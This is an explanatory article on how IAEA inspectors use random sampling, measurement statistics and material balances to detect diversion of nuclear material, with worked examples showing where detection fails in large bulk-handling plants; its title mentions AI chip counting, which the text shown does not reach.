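# Where random sampling fails in large nuclear bulk-handling plants, and what that means for counting AI chips

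## How do inspectors use random samples to detect missing nuclear material?

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons accept these checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Uranium and plutonium can fuel a power reactor or, in the right form, a bomb. The IAEA therefore looks for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful activities to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to find out what a state did with missing material (IAEA, 1985).

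The plant's operator measures the nuclear material, records what comes in and goes out, and periodically takes a physical inventory of everything on hand. A national or regional authority sends the resulting figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's books, and the books with the material itself. They assume that diversion could have happened anywhere. The IAEA's guide compares this to airport security, where staff treat every bag as if it might hold something prohibited, without suspecting any particular passenger.

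A state that removes plutonium can try to hide the loss in two ways. It can leave the records unchanged, so that a can listed at 2 kg now holds less, or it can let the loss appear in the plant's overall balance as material unaccounted for (MUF) and hope that it passes for measurement error. Inspectors use random sampling to detect false records. They cannot check every item with perfect sensitivity, so they check a random selection, which keeps the operator from knowing in advance which cans are safe to tamper with. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues) describes the aim as creating a risk of early detection, which should also deter a state from trying.

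### How much, and how soon

The standard agreement for treaty members gives the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it contains no numbers for "timely" or "significant". An advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers in 1977 (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*), and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning.

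A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is larger than the amount in a finished weapon because it allows for losses in processing. The detection deadline is based on the conversion time, which is how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The SQs and conversion times below come from the current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors must check for a sudden removal, come from the 2001 edition.

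| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
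| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors must be able to conclude that no SQ has gone missing over a material balance period, the time between two physical inventories. They must also be able to rule out abrupt diversion, the removal of an SQ all at once, within the shorter times in the last column. Only the first requirement covers protracted diversion, the removal of an SQ in many small portions.

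The one-month timeliness goal is based on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has hidden facilities ready to turn stolen material into bomb parts. That assumption is much less plausible where a state has given the IAEA wider access under an additional protocol and the IAEA has concluded that the state has no undeclared material or activities. The IAEA can then apply integrated safeguards, a combination of all its measures fitted to that state, with longer timeliness goals and lighter checks at some plants. It now sets its targets state by state, for instance as a required probability of detecting the loss of one SQ within a given period.

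Cochran thinks the IAEA's SQs are too large and its one-month detection goal is too slow. He finds the IAEA's conversion time for metal reasonable, because Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, must have made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But at that speed, a state could finish its components weeks before the inspection meant to catch the theft. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state that has got that far. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a technically skilled state could get a 20-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium, and a less skilled one from 6 kg. It proposed cutting the SQs for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, but the IAEA has kept its SQ for plutonium at 8 kg. The choice of SQ greatly affects how many items an inspector must check.

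### Things to count and things to measure

Inspectors rely mainly on counting at item facilities, such as most reactors and stores of reactor fuel, where all the material stays in separate, identifiable units that nobody opens on site. They count the units, read their identification numbers, look for signs of tampering and take some measurements from outside. The count should match the records exactly, so measurement error can't explain a missing fuel assembly.

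A bulk-handling facility processes material in loose form: powder, liquid, gas, or pellets too numerous to identify one by one. The main kinds are

- reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel;
- enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235;
- conversion plants, which change the material's chemical form;
- fuel fabrication plants, which make the finished fuel.

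The amount of nuclear material in a bulk-handling plant is always a measured figure, so the books never balance to the gram, even when everyone is honest.

An inspector can count a sealed can of plutonium oxide powder and read its label, but only a measurement will show whether all the powder is still inside.

### Strata, defects and errors

Before sampling, inspectors sort the material into strata. A stratum is a group of items or batches similar enough to treat as one population. They contain the same kind of material in similar amounts, and the operator obtained their declared values in the same way. Ideally, large containers go in a different stratum from small ones, and uniform powder goes in a different stratum from mixed scrap. Each stratum gets its own sampling plan.

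A defect is an item whose true content differs from its declared content by more than measurement error can explain. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect. A gross defect is missing all or most of its material, a partial defect is missing a sizeable part, and a bias defect is missing only a small fraction.

Inspectors need different tests for defects of different sizes. For large defects, the IAEA (1982) gives the example, in a manual on statistical methods, of tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should. A simple radiation detector can do the same job. Finding a small shortfall takes careful weighing and a chemical analysis of a sample of the contents, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors therefore usually divide the sample, checking many items quickly and a few precisely.

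Measuring instruments have two kinds of error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so the average of ten weighings of the same can is more reliable than any single weighing. Systematic error is common to a whole series of measurements. A scale that reads 1% high adds 20 g to the reading for every 2 kg can, and averaging a hundred weighings does not remove that error.

Because instruments are imperfect, an inspection can miss a real loss or raise a false alarm. The detection probability is the chance that it raises an alarm if a stated amount, usually one SQ, is missing. The false alarm probability is the chance that it raises one when nothing is missing. In 1985 the IAEA planned for detection probabilities of 90–95% and false alarm probabilities below 5%. Its current glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities for planning samples, and gives 1% as an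 example of a false alarm probability. An alarm starts an investigation, and most alarms have innocent causes, such as a recording mistake.

To detect missing material from a sample, an inspector has to select at least one defective item and then recognise it as defective. The standard sample-size formula covers only the selection and assumes that the inspector will recognise any defective item selected.

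### How large a sample?

Suppose a stratum has N items, r of them are defective, and the inspector is willing to accept a probability b of missing them all. The number of items to check is approximately

n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

rounded up to a whole number. The reasoning is short. If the inspector checks n items out of N, any particular defective item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All r of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. It is approximate because the inspector does not put an item back after checking it, so each draw slightly changes the odds for the next. The exact probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The IAEA's manual also gives a closer approximation, n = ½(1 − b^(1/r))(2N − r + 1), for cases in which r is not small compared with N. There the simple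 formula asks for more items than necessary, so the error is on the safe side.

The IAEA counts finding a single defective item in the sample as detection, because any rule that tolerated one or two would need a larger sample to give the same protection.

Suppose a store has 2,000 cans, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium, for a declared total of 4,000 kg, or 500 SQs. Someone has removed 8 kg, or 0.2% of the total, and the inspector wants a 95% chance of detecting the loss, so b is 0.05. The number of cans the inspector needs to sample depends on how the thief removed the material. The table gives the formula's results to the nearest can, with two lower detection targets for comparison.

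| How the 8 kg was taken | Kind of defect | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cans emptied | Gross | 318 | 875 | 1,054 |
| 8 cans half emptied | Partial | 166 | 500 | 625 |
| 20 g from each of 400 cans | Bias | 3 | 11 | 15 |

The exact calculation for the 95% column gives 1,054, 624 and 14, so for a store like this the simple formula is good enough.

If four of the 2,000 cans in a store are empty, an inspector must check more than half the cans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one. Certainty requires checking 1,997, all but three. A 50% chance requires checking only 318, which helps explain why the IAEA does not demand the highest detection probability everywhere.

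An inspector has to check the same share of the cans in a large store as in a small one. Opinion polls are different because the pollster wants to estimate a proportion, and a sample of a thousand people does that about as well for a large country as for a small one. The inspector is looking for a fixed amount of missing plutonium, which means a fixed number of empty cans however many full ones surround them. In the formula, the share of items to check, n/N, depends only on b and r. With 20,000 cans and the same four empty, the inspector would have to check about 10,540.

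The size of the SQ affects the sample size in the same way. If the IAEA adopted the eightfold cut that Cochran's organisation proposed, the amount to detect would be 1 kg, and a thief could take it all from one can. Then r would be 1, and the 95% target would require checking 1,900 of the 2,000 cans, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

Real plants have several strata, and a thief can take some material from each. A sampling plan that would probably detect the loss of a full SQ from one stratum is less likely to detect the loss of a fraction of an SQ. Bevill and colleagues calculated the effect for an enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures: 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched and 600 of natural. Of the combinations they searched, the hardest to detect took about four-fifths of an SQ from the enriched cylinders and the rest from the depleted ones.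 Inspectors had an 11.2% chance of detecting it. Most of that chance came from the enriched stratum, where the thief needed to tamper with only one cylinder and inspectors checked 44 of the 500, giving them an 8.8% chance of finding it.

Within a single stratum, the formula seems to favour the inspector when the thief takes less from each can, because stealing the same total then means taking from more cans. A sample of 1,054 cans, large enough for the four empty cans, would include at least one of eight half-empty cans more than 99% of the time. If the thief takes from 400 cans, one can in five is defective, and a sample of fifteen will almost certainly include one. But these are the chances of detecting the theft only if the inspector recognises every defective can in the sample. An inspector can recognise an empty can by lifting it. Each of the 400 cans still holds 1.98 kg of its original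 2 kg, so it is much harder to tell from an untouched one.

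## Why does sampling fail when a little is taken from each of thousands of items?

An inspector who remeasures a can has to decide how large a difference from the declared figure counts as a defect. The IAEA's threshold is three standard deviations, or three times the typical size of the measurement error.

Suppose that the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5%, or 10 g for a can declared to hold 2 kg. The inspector then calls a can defective only if it measures more than 30 g short. Only about 16% of the 400 tampered cans, each 20 g short, would measure that far short. The sample of fifteen would therefore raise an alarm only about 38% of the time.

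### The chance of recognising a defective can

Bevill and colleagues set out how the IAEA combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of recognising it. Suppose a thief wants a total amount M and takes equal shares of it from r items, each declared to contain x. The fraction missing from each item is then f = M/(rx). If the measurement method has a relative standard deviation δ, the probability that one check recognises a defective item is

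p = 1 − Φ( (3δ − f) / ((1 − f)δ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below z. The top of the fraction is the distance between the missing share and the alarm threshold. If the thief takes exactly 3δ from an item, the inspector has an even chance of recognising it. If the thief takes much more, p is close to 1. As f shrinks towards zero, p falls to 0.135%, which is the chance that a check on an untouched item raises a false alarm.

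This version of the formula applies when the operator overstates what an item contains. An operator can also understate a delivery and remove the surplus later. In that case the inspector looks for a measurement that is too high, and (1 − f) becomes (1 + f).

A sample of n items may contain no defective items, one, or several. If P(i) is the hypergeometric probability that it contains exactly i of them, the inspector fails to recognise all i with probability (1 − p)^i, and the detection probability is

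DP = 1 − Σ P(i)(1 − p)^i

summed over all possible values of i. The IAEA may use up to three measurement methods in one stratum, each with its own error and sample size, and the full formula multiplies the chances of escaping each of them. It assumes that the errors are purely random, so that one can's error has no bearing on the next can's.

The inspector does not know r, because the thief chooses it. The IAEA therefore calculates the detection probability for many values of r and reports the lowest. The smallest possible r is the fewest items that together hold enough material. The largest is the number of items in the stratum, or a lower number if nobody could plausibly hide tampering with more.

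### Four grams from every can

The table applies these formulas to the store of 2,000 cans, from which someone has taken 8 kg. The inspector makes 100 precise measurements with an error of 0.5%. These figures, and the later ones for the same store, are original calculations.

| Cans affected | Missing from each | Chance that one check recognises an affected can | Detection probability with 100 checks |
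|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 kg | Almost 100% | 19% |
| 20 | 400 g | Almost 100% | 64% |
| 100 | 80 g | Almost 100% | Over 99% |
| 400 | 20 g | 16% | 96% |
| 800 | 10 g | 2.2% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 4 g | 0.46% | 37% |

The thief is more likely to be caught in the middle rows of the table than at either end. When four cans are empty, the inspector may not pick any of them to check, but adding enough quick checks solves that problem. No quick check will help in the last row, where each can is short by 4 g, or 0.2%, which is less than half of one standard deviation.

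When a thief has taken something from every can, every can in the sample is defective. The probability of detection is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that measuring one defective can raises an alarm and n is the number of cans measured. To reach 90%, the inspector needs about 500 precise measurements. But each measurement of an untouched can also has a 0.135% chance of raising an alarm. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of theft, because 500 measurements at a store with nothing missing would produce at least one about 49% of the time.

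Measuring the suspect can again would not help much either. Because the can is only 4 g short, the second result will most likely fall within the limits, and the inspector will attribute the first to measurement error. Lowering the alarm threshold to two standard deviations would let a sample of 100 detect the theft more than 99% of the time, but it would also cause a false alarm in 90% of inspections where nothing is missing.

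The difficulty comes from the size of the store. Taking 8 kg evenly from a store of 200 cans would remove 40 g from each, and a single precise check of one can would detect that loss about 85% of the time. As the stock grows, a significant quantity becomes a smaller fraction of it, until the share missing from each can is well within the measurement error.

Opening 2,000 sealed cans without leaving traces would be hard, which is one reason to put an upper limit on r. But the operator of a bulk-handling plant fills the cans itself, so it could more easily put 1,996 g into each one and declare 2,000 g.

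Thieves can also take too little from each item for some instruments to detect. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an item facility, a pond holding 2,500 used fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a bundle of 96 pins containing 2 kg of plutonium in total. Inspectors have three instruments. The quickest detects a false assembly only if all the pins are gone, the next if at least 30% are gone, and the slowest if a single pin is gone. If inspectors make 10, 65 and 25 measurements with these instruments respectively, the thief does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, because the second instrument could detect the loss of 29. Taking 28 leaves the inspectors only a 13% chance of detecting the theft.

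### Unequal cans and unequal thefts

The calculation assumes that all items in a stratum held the same amount before the theft. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, called this assumption "generally invalid to some extent". The IAEA uses the average of the operator's declared values, while a thief who wants to empty as few cans as possible will choose the fullest. If three cans in the store held 2.7 kg each, the thief could empty only those three. The inspector would then need to check 1,263 cans for a 95% chance of finding an emptied one, compared with 1,054 if the thief had to empty four.

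The number of cans a thief needs therefore depends on how their contents vary. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, modelled each item's mass as a random variable. The required sample size and the detection probability then also become random, so a planner can work only with their expected values.

The IAEA also assumes that the thief takes the same amount from every item affected. This keeps the mathematics simple, but a thief could take different amounts. Krieger's group tested one unequal theft from a pond of 2,000 assemblies, under an inspection plan designed for a 50% detection probability. The thief took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others. The inspectors' chance of detecting this was about 91%.

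They also calculated that the chance would fall to 85% if inspectors used the instruments in a different order. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, simulated the inspection thousands of times and found a 91% chance in either order. They traced the 85% figure to an error in the earlier formula, which left out some of the defective assemblies, and proved that the order makes no difference for thefts of this type.

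Although one unequal theft is easier to detect than planned, others may not be. Krieger and colleagues left open whether equal shares are the worst case for the inspector. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) also tested the equal-shares assumption by simulation and found "significant complexity" in the results for partial-defect measurements. The IAEA's lowest detection probability is therefore the lowest among thefts that take equal shares, but an unequal theft might have a lower one.

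### A theft from several strata

Bevill and colleagues describe a hypothetical enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Inspectors use a rough, a medium and a precise method in each stratum. The table gives the number of measurements, with the relative standard deviation in brackets.

| Stratum | Cylinders | Content of each | One SQ | Rough | Medium | Precise |
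|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | 700 | 5,333 kg uranium | 20,000 kg uranium | 14 (15%) | 10 (10%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Enriched | 500 | 60 kg uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 25 (15%) | 12 (2%) | 7 (0.1%) |
| Natural | 600 | 8,000 kg uranium | 10,000 kg uranium | 40 (15%) | 20 (5%) | 4 (0.2%) |

If the thief takes a full SQ from one stratum, the natural uranium is the best target, with a detection probability of 13.2%. Putting the plant's numbers into the formula shows that the thief achieves this by taking roughly 9% of the contents of each of about 14 cylinders. The medium method has an alarm threshold of 15% in this stratum, so it will usually miss a 9% loss. The four precise measurements would detect a loss of that size, but they are unlikely to include one of the 14 cylinders.

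The best split theft, with its 11.2% chance of detection, takes 0.8 SQ from the enriched stratum because that is all one cylinder holds. Tampering with a second enriched cylinder would raise the chance of detection in that stratum to about 17%. Taking the remaining 0.2 SQ from the depleted stratum adds much less risk, with a 2.6% chance of detection there. By the same formula, the thief achieves this by removing about 18 kg from each of some 230 depleted cylinders, a third of one percent of their contents.

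In its 1982 manual, the IAEA showed that splitting a theft between strata need not help the thief. Suppose inspectors sample enough items in each stratum that they would miss a theft of M from it with probability b. If the thief takes a share s of M from one stratum, the inspectors miss that part with probability b^s. The shares add up to 1, so the product of these probabilities, the chance of missing the whole theft, is still b. The IAEA checked this result on a fuel fabrication plant with seven strata and a target of 1,500 kg of uranium. For three ways of dividing the theft, the probability of missing it was between 4.3% and 4.9%, just under the planned 5%.

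That proof holds only if inspectors recognise every defect they select and the number of defective items is strictly proportional to the amount taken. Neither condition is met in the enrichment plant. Inspectors often fail to recognise small defects, and a thief who reduces the enriched share from 1 SQ to 0.8 SQ halves the number of cylinders affected.

The thief's gain from splitting is modest in the published examples. In a second example from Bevill's group, with four strata of plutonium, splitting lowered the detection probability from 90.8% to 84.6%. Krieger's group found a drop from 90% to 88.1% in a pond with two kinds of fuel assembly, and a few more measurements of each kind brought it back to 90% for every split they considered. The detection probability in the enrichment plant is low mainly because the inspectors take so few measurements.

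### What can inspectors afford?

In the fuel pond, an experienced inspector needs three seconds per assembly with the quickest instrument, a minute or two with the second, and seven minutes with the slowest, including two to move the assembly into place. Reaching a 90% detection probability in the pond of 2,500 assemblies takes 172, 543 and 379 measurements, respectively. The measurements take about 53 hours in total, including about 44 with the slowest instrument. Krieger and colleagues call this unrealistic. Even a 50% detection probability takes 17 hours, which is still too long.

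The most precise way to measure powder is to weigh it and chemically analyse a small sample. The chemical step is called destructive analysis because it uses up the sample. Weighing, sampling and analysis each add error. If the powder is not uniform, even a perfect analysis of the sample will give the wrong answer for the can.

Inspectors therefore make very few such measurements. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016), by Burr, Krieger and colleagues, all then at the IAEA, describes 100 paired measurements by operator and inspector in one inspection period as "unrealistically large" and treats ten as typical. Bevill's example has four to seven precise measurements per stratum. The IAEA's manual suggests a working minimum of three, because a single comparison gives little information.

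By this standard, the 500 precise measurements for the plutonium store are about fifty times what inspectors can usually manage. With ten measurements and the three-standard-deviation rule, they would have a less than 5% chance of detecting the loss of 4 g from every can.

### Averaging the differences

The rule for single cans wastes information. If all 100 cans in a sample measure a few grams short on average, that pattern is suspicious even though no can is 30 g short. Inspectors test for such patterns with the D statistic:

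D = (N/n) Σ (O − I)

Here O is the operator's value for an item, I is the inspector's, and the sum runs over the n items in the sample. Dividing by n gives the average difference, and multiplying by N, the number of items in the stratum, scales it up to the whole stratum. If every can in the store is 4 g short, the average difference should be about 4 g, and D about 8 kg.

The variance of D, which is the square of its standard deviation, has a random part and a systematic part. If the size of the errors does not depend on an item's content, it is

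σ_D² = N²(σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R is the random error of a single difference and σ_S is the error common to all of them. Each combines the operator's error and the inspector's.

Averaging works very well if there is no systematic error. The random error of one difference is 10 g, so the error of an average of 100 differences is 10/√100 = 1 g. The 4 g shortfall is then four standard deviations instead of less than half of one. With a 5% false alarm rate, the inspector has about a 99% chance of detecting the theft, compared with 37% before from the same 100 measurements. With ten measurements, the number the inspector can realistically make, the chance is about 35%.

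The D statistic is much less useful when a few cans have lost a lot. If four of the 2,000 cans are empty, about 81% of samples of 100 will contain none of them, and D will look normal. In *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, Franklin (1984) derived D's variance without assuming any particular cause for the differences. The variance has two terms, one from the inspector's measurement error and one from which items happen to be sampled. The second term is small if every can is short by the same amount, but larger if the shortfalls are uneven, which makes D vary more from sample to sample. To allow for this when planning, the IAEA commonly assumed that the random variance of D would be four times larger in a stratum with a theft than in one without.

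Burr and colleagues compared the two tests on a stratum of 200 items containing about 15 kg each, with a sample of 30 items. When the operator had overstated 10 items by 8 kg each, item-by-item testing detected this with a probability of 65%, compared with 27% for the D statistic. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the paper's conclusion and error sizes fit the order given here.) When 40 items were false, the D statistic did better, at 14% against 6%, but both probabilities are too low to be useful. The paper assumes very large measurement errors, and its alarm threshold for D would by itself produce a false alarm about 16% of the time.

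Inspectors have a reason to use both tests because each covers a weakness of the other. Under the IAEA's manual, they calculate one sample size for recognising individual defects and another for the D statistic, then use the larger in each stratum. A sample planned only for D might be too small to catch a thief who takes a medium amount from a moderate number of cans. Such a thief takes slightly too little from each can for the quick checks to recognise, and relies on the small precise sample missing the affected cans.

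The sampling plans the IAEA has used more recently assume only item-by-item tests. Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, compared such a plan with one using only the D statistic and one using both tests. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, also studied the combination, because the D statistic is better at detecting bias defects. They examined whether using both tests would let inspectors take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability.

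A second test also adds false alarms. With 100 measurements in a store where nothing has been taken, the item-by-item rule raises a false alarm about 13% of the time and the D test 5% of the time. An inspector who used both would get a false alarm in roughly one inspection out of six, unless they raised the thresholds, which would lower the probability of detection.

### Errors that do not average out

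The 99% result depends on the errors being random. Suppose there is also a systematic error between the two sets of measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, perhaps because the inspector's instrument was calibrated slightly wrong for the whole visit. For a 2 kg can this is 4 g, the amount the thief took from each can. An average shortfall of 4 g could easily come from the calibration error.

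With this error, the detection probability from 100 measurements falls from 99% to about 25%. Measuring all 2,000 cans would raise it only to 26%, because more measurements reduce only the random part, σ_R²/n, which is already small. The systematic part of σ_D is 0.2% of 4,000 kg, or 8 kg, however many cans the inspector measures.

The error could be larger than 0.2%. In one example, Burr and colleagues give the inspector a systematic error of 0.5%, because inspectors often measure the material from outside, which is less accurate than the operator's chemical analysis.

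The IAEA manual's formula for the D test's sample size can give a negative answer, which means that the systematic error is too large for any sample to reach the target detection probability. The planner must then accept a lower probability and calculate again. The manual advises planners to look at how detection improves with sample size rather than fix on a single target, since extra measurements may improve it very little.

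Inspectors also have to estimate the size of these errors, usually from differences between operator and inspector measurements at earlier inspections. Burr's group simulated this for a stratum of 200 items where the right sample size was 22. When the planner had only four earlier pairs of measurements, the calculated sample size was typically off by about 13. With 500 earlier pairs, it was still off by about 6. An inspector who underestimates the systematic error will set the alarm threshold too low and get more false alarms than planned.

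For a 95% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, σ_D can be at most the missing amount divided by 3.3. For 8 kg of plutonium, the limit is 2.4 kg, or 0.06% of the 4,000 kg in the store, and the systematic error alone has to be smaller than that.

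## What if measurement error is larger than the amount to be detected?

Measurement error in a store applies only to the material on the shelves, but in a processing plant it applies to everything that passes through in a year, which can be many times the stock on hand. The main test for losses in such a plant is the material balance, and its error can be far larger than an SQ.

### The material balance

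At the end of each balance period, the operator calculates

MUF = BI + R − S − EI

where BI is the beginning inventory, R the receipts, S the shipments (including waste) and EI the ending inventory. The IAEA's 1982 manual gives an example with 1,000 units at the start, 500 received, 800 shipped and 700 left at the end, so that MUF is zero. If someone removes 100 units and the operator truthfully reports the 600 that are left, MUF is 100.

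Because each term is measured, MUF is almost never exactly zero. The operator, the state authority and the IAEA each compare it with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give it. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add up:

σ_MUF² = Var(BI) + Var(R) + Var(S) + Var(EI)

An error in measuring what went out distorts the balance as much as an equal error in measuring what came in, even though outputs are subtracted.

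Each term is itself a sum of many measurements. If a term consists of N equal batches, its variance is

N a² + N² b²

where a is the random error of one batch and b is the systematic error that all the batches share. Suppose a plant receives 800 batches of 10 kg of plutonium in a year. If each measurement has a purely random error of 1%, or 0.1 kg, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is uncertain by 0.1 × √800, or 2.8 kg. If the 1% error is systematic, every batch is wrong in the same direction, and the total is uncertain by 80 kg.

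Some systematic errors cancel. If the same scale weighs receipts and shipments and reads 1% high, it inflates both by the same proportion, and the balance hardly changes. Little of this cancellation happens at a reprocessing plant, because it receives plutonium dissolved together with uranium and radioactive waste but ships it purified, and the two forms need different measurement methods. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, expected disagreement between the methods, and between the reference materials used to calibrate them, to set the final limit on accuracy.

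### The 3.29-sigma rule

A balance combines so many measurements that its total error roughly follows a normal distribution, whatever the distributions of the individual errors. If nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero with standard deviation σ_MUF. A normal variable has a 5% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations, so the inspector sets the alarm threshold at 1.645 σ_MUF to keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

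If an amount M is missing, MUF varies around M instead. For a 95% chance of an alarm, M must lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss the test can reliably detect is therefore

M = (1.645 + 1.645) σ_MUF = 3.29 σ_MUF

The chance of detecting any other loss M is Φ(M/σ_MUF − 1.645). A loss of half the reliably detectable amount equals the alarm threshold, so it has an even chance of raising the alarm.

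A higher alarm threshold means a loss must be larger to be detected reliably. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives the usual threshold as two to three standard deviations. For a 95% chance of being detected, a loss must then be 3.6 to 4.6 standard deviations, depending on the threshold.

### Thirty bombs' worth of uncertainty

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the rule to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He assumed one physical inventory a year and a 1% error in measuring the plutonium passing through, then the IAEA's standard for reprocessing plants. He calculated that the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 SQs (reported in Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran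 and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

Miller's figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and a sigma-MUF of about 75 kg. The alarm threshold is then 123 kg, so the plant could report 100 kg of plutonium (more than 12 SQs) unaccounted for without triggering an alarm.

If 8 kg is missing, the test raises an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. The test is therefore almost useless for telling whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. The table shows how it would improve with a smaller measurement error. Apart from Miller's 246 kg, the figures are original calculations for the same throughput.

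| Error on annual throughput | Sigma-MUF | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 kg | 246 kg | 6% |
| 0.5% | 37 kg | 123 kg | 8% |
| 0.3% | 22 kg | 74 kg | 10% |
| 0.1% | 7.5 kg | 25 kg | 28% |
| 0.03% | 2.2 kg | 7.4 kg | 97% |

Halving the measurement error from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of detecting 8 kg by less than two percentage points. Most of the gain comes only after sigma-MUF falls below the amount to be detected.

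For a time, the IAEA accepted this limit and set a relaxed target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on the loss it could realistically detect from a plant's accounts. According to Lyman, the IAEA's 1991 criteria no longer included this goal.

### Does the 1% figure still stand?

The 1% figure still formally applies. It belongs to a set of standards from the 1970s, one for each type of plant, for the error in closing a whole material balance. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) describes these standards as still usable as outer limits. It adds that nobody has revised them and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago.

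The 2022 document instead sets targets for single measurements, with separate values for random and systematic error. The targets are meant to be achievable in ordinary working conditions. The IAEA derives them mainly from its records of paired operator and inspector measurements, which go back more than 30 years. The document does not combine the targets into a new figure for a whole reprocessing plant, because that figure would depend on how the plant measures its material and how much it holds.

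Some of the error targets are far below 1%. A reprocessing plant measures incoming plutonium in an accountability tank, a calibrated vessel where staff measure the solution's volume and sample it for analysis. For a carefully calibrated tank in a new, large plant, the volume targets are 0.05% random error and 0.1% systematic error. A less demanding set of targets for such tanks is 0.3% random and 0.2% systematic. Tanks inside the process have combined targets of 0.28% for concentrated solutions and 1.4% for dilute ones.

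Even the smallest of these errors is too large for Rokkasho's throughput. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability requires a sigma-MUF of at most 2.4 kg, or about 0.03% of a year's plutonium. If one tank calibration serves for the whole year, its systematic error of 0.1% contributes 7.5 kg, three times that limit. The operator must also add the errors in the plutonium concentration, the product, the waste and the two inventories. A modern plant should do much better than Miller's 246 kg, but an annual balance still cannot reliably detect the loss of one SQ.

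Other early estimates were more optimistic than Miller's but led to a similar conclusion. Hakkila and colleagues modelled the Barnwell reprocessing plant in South Carolina, assuming that inspectors could measure as accurately as the operator. With a 360-day balance, the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg from the chemical separation area was 20%, which corresponds to a sigma-MUF of about 10 kg. With a 7-day balance it was 97%, which is the argument for closing balances more often. Hakkila and colleagues attributed the difficulty of detecting slow losses to high throughput and "irreducible measurement uncertainties".

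### The same plant at three sizes

Measurement error can exceed one SQ in large fuel plants that handle low-enriched uranium, even though this uranium is easier to measure than dissolved spent fuel and its SQ is much larger. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, modelled a plant that converts uranium hexafluoride to oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets and seals them in fuel rods. The uranium is enriched to 3%, so the SQ of 75 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to 2,500 kg of uranium.

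They kept the measurement errors fixed and enlarged the plant by adding batches. Sigma-MUF stayed at about 0.3% of throughput, the international standard for this type of plant, so it grew in proportion to the plant. The table shows their values for a plant that keeps about a third of a year's throughput in stock. The last two columns are original calculations for one annual test of MUF with a 5% false alarm probability.

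| Throughput per year | Sigma-MUF | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 2,500 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 596 kg | 1,960 kg | Over 99% |
| 400 tonnes | 1,189 kg | 3,910 kg | 68% |
| 600 tonnes | 1,781 kg | 5,860 kg | 40% |

With the same instruments, the smallest plant meets the goal with some margin, and the largest falls far short of it. A larger stock also adds error. If the plant keeps about 80% of a year's throughput on hand, sigma-MUF rises to 0.37% of throughput, and the chance of detection at 600 tonnes drops to 30%.

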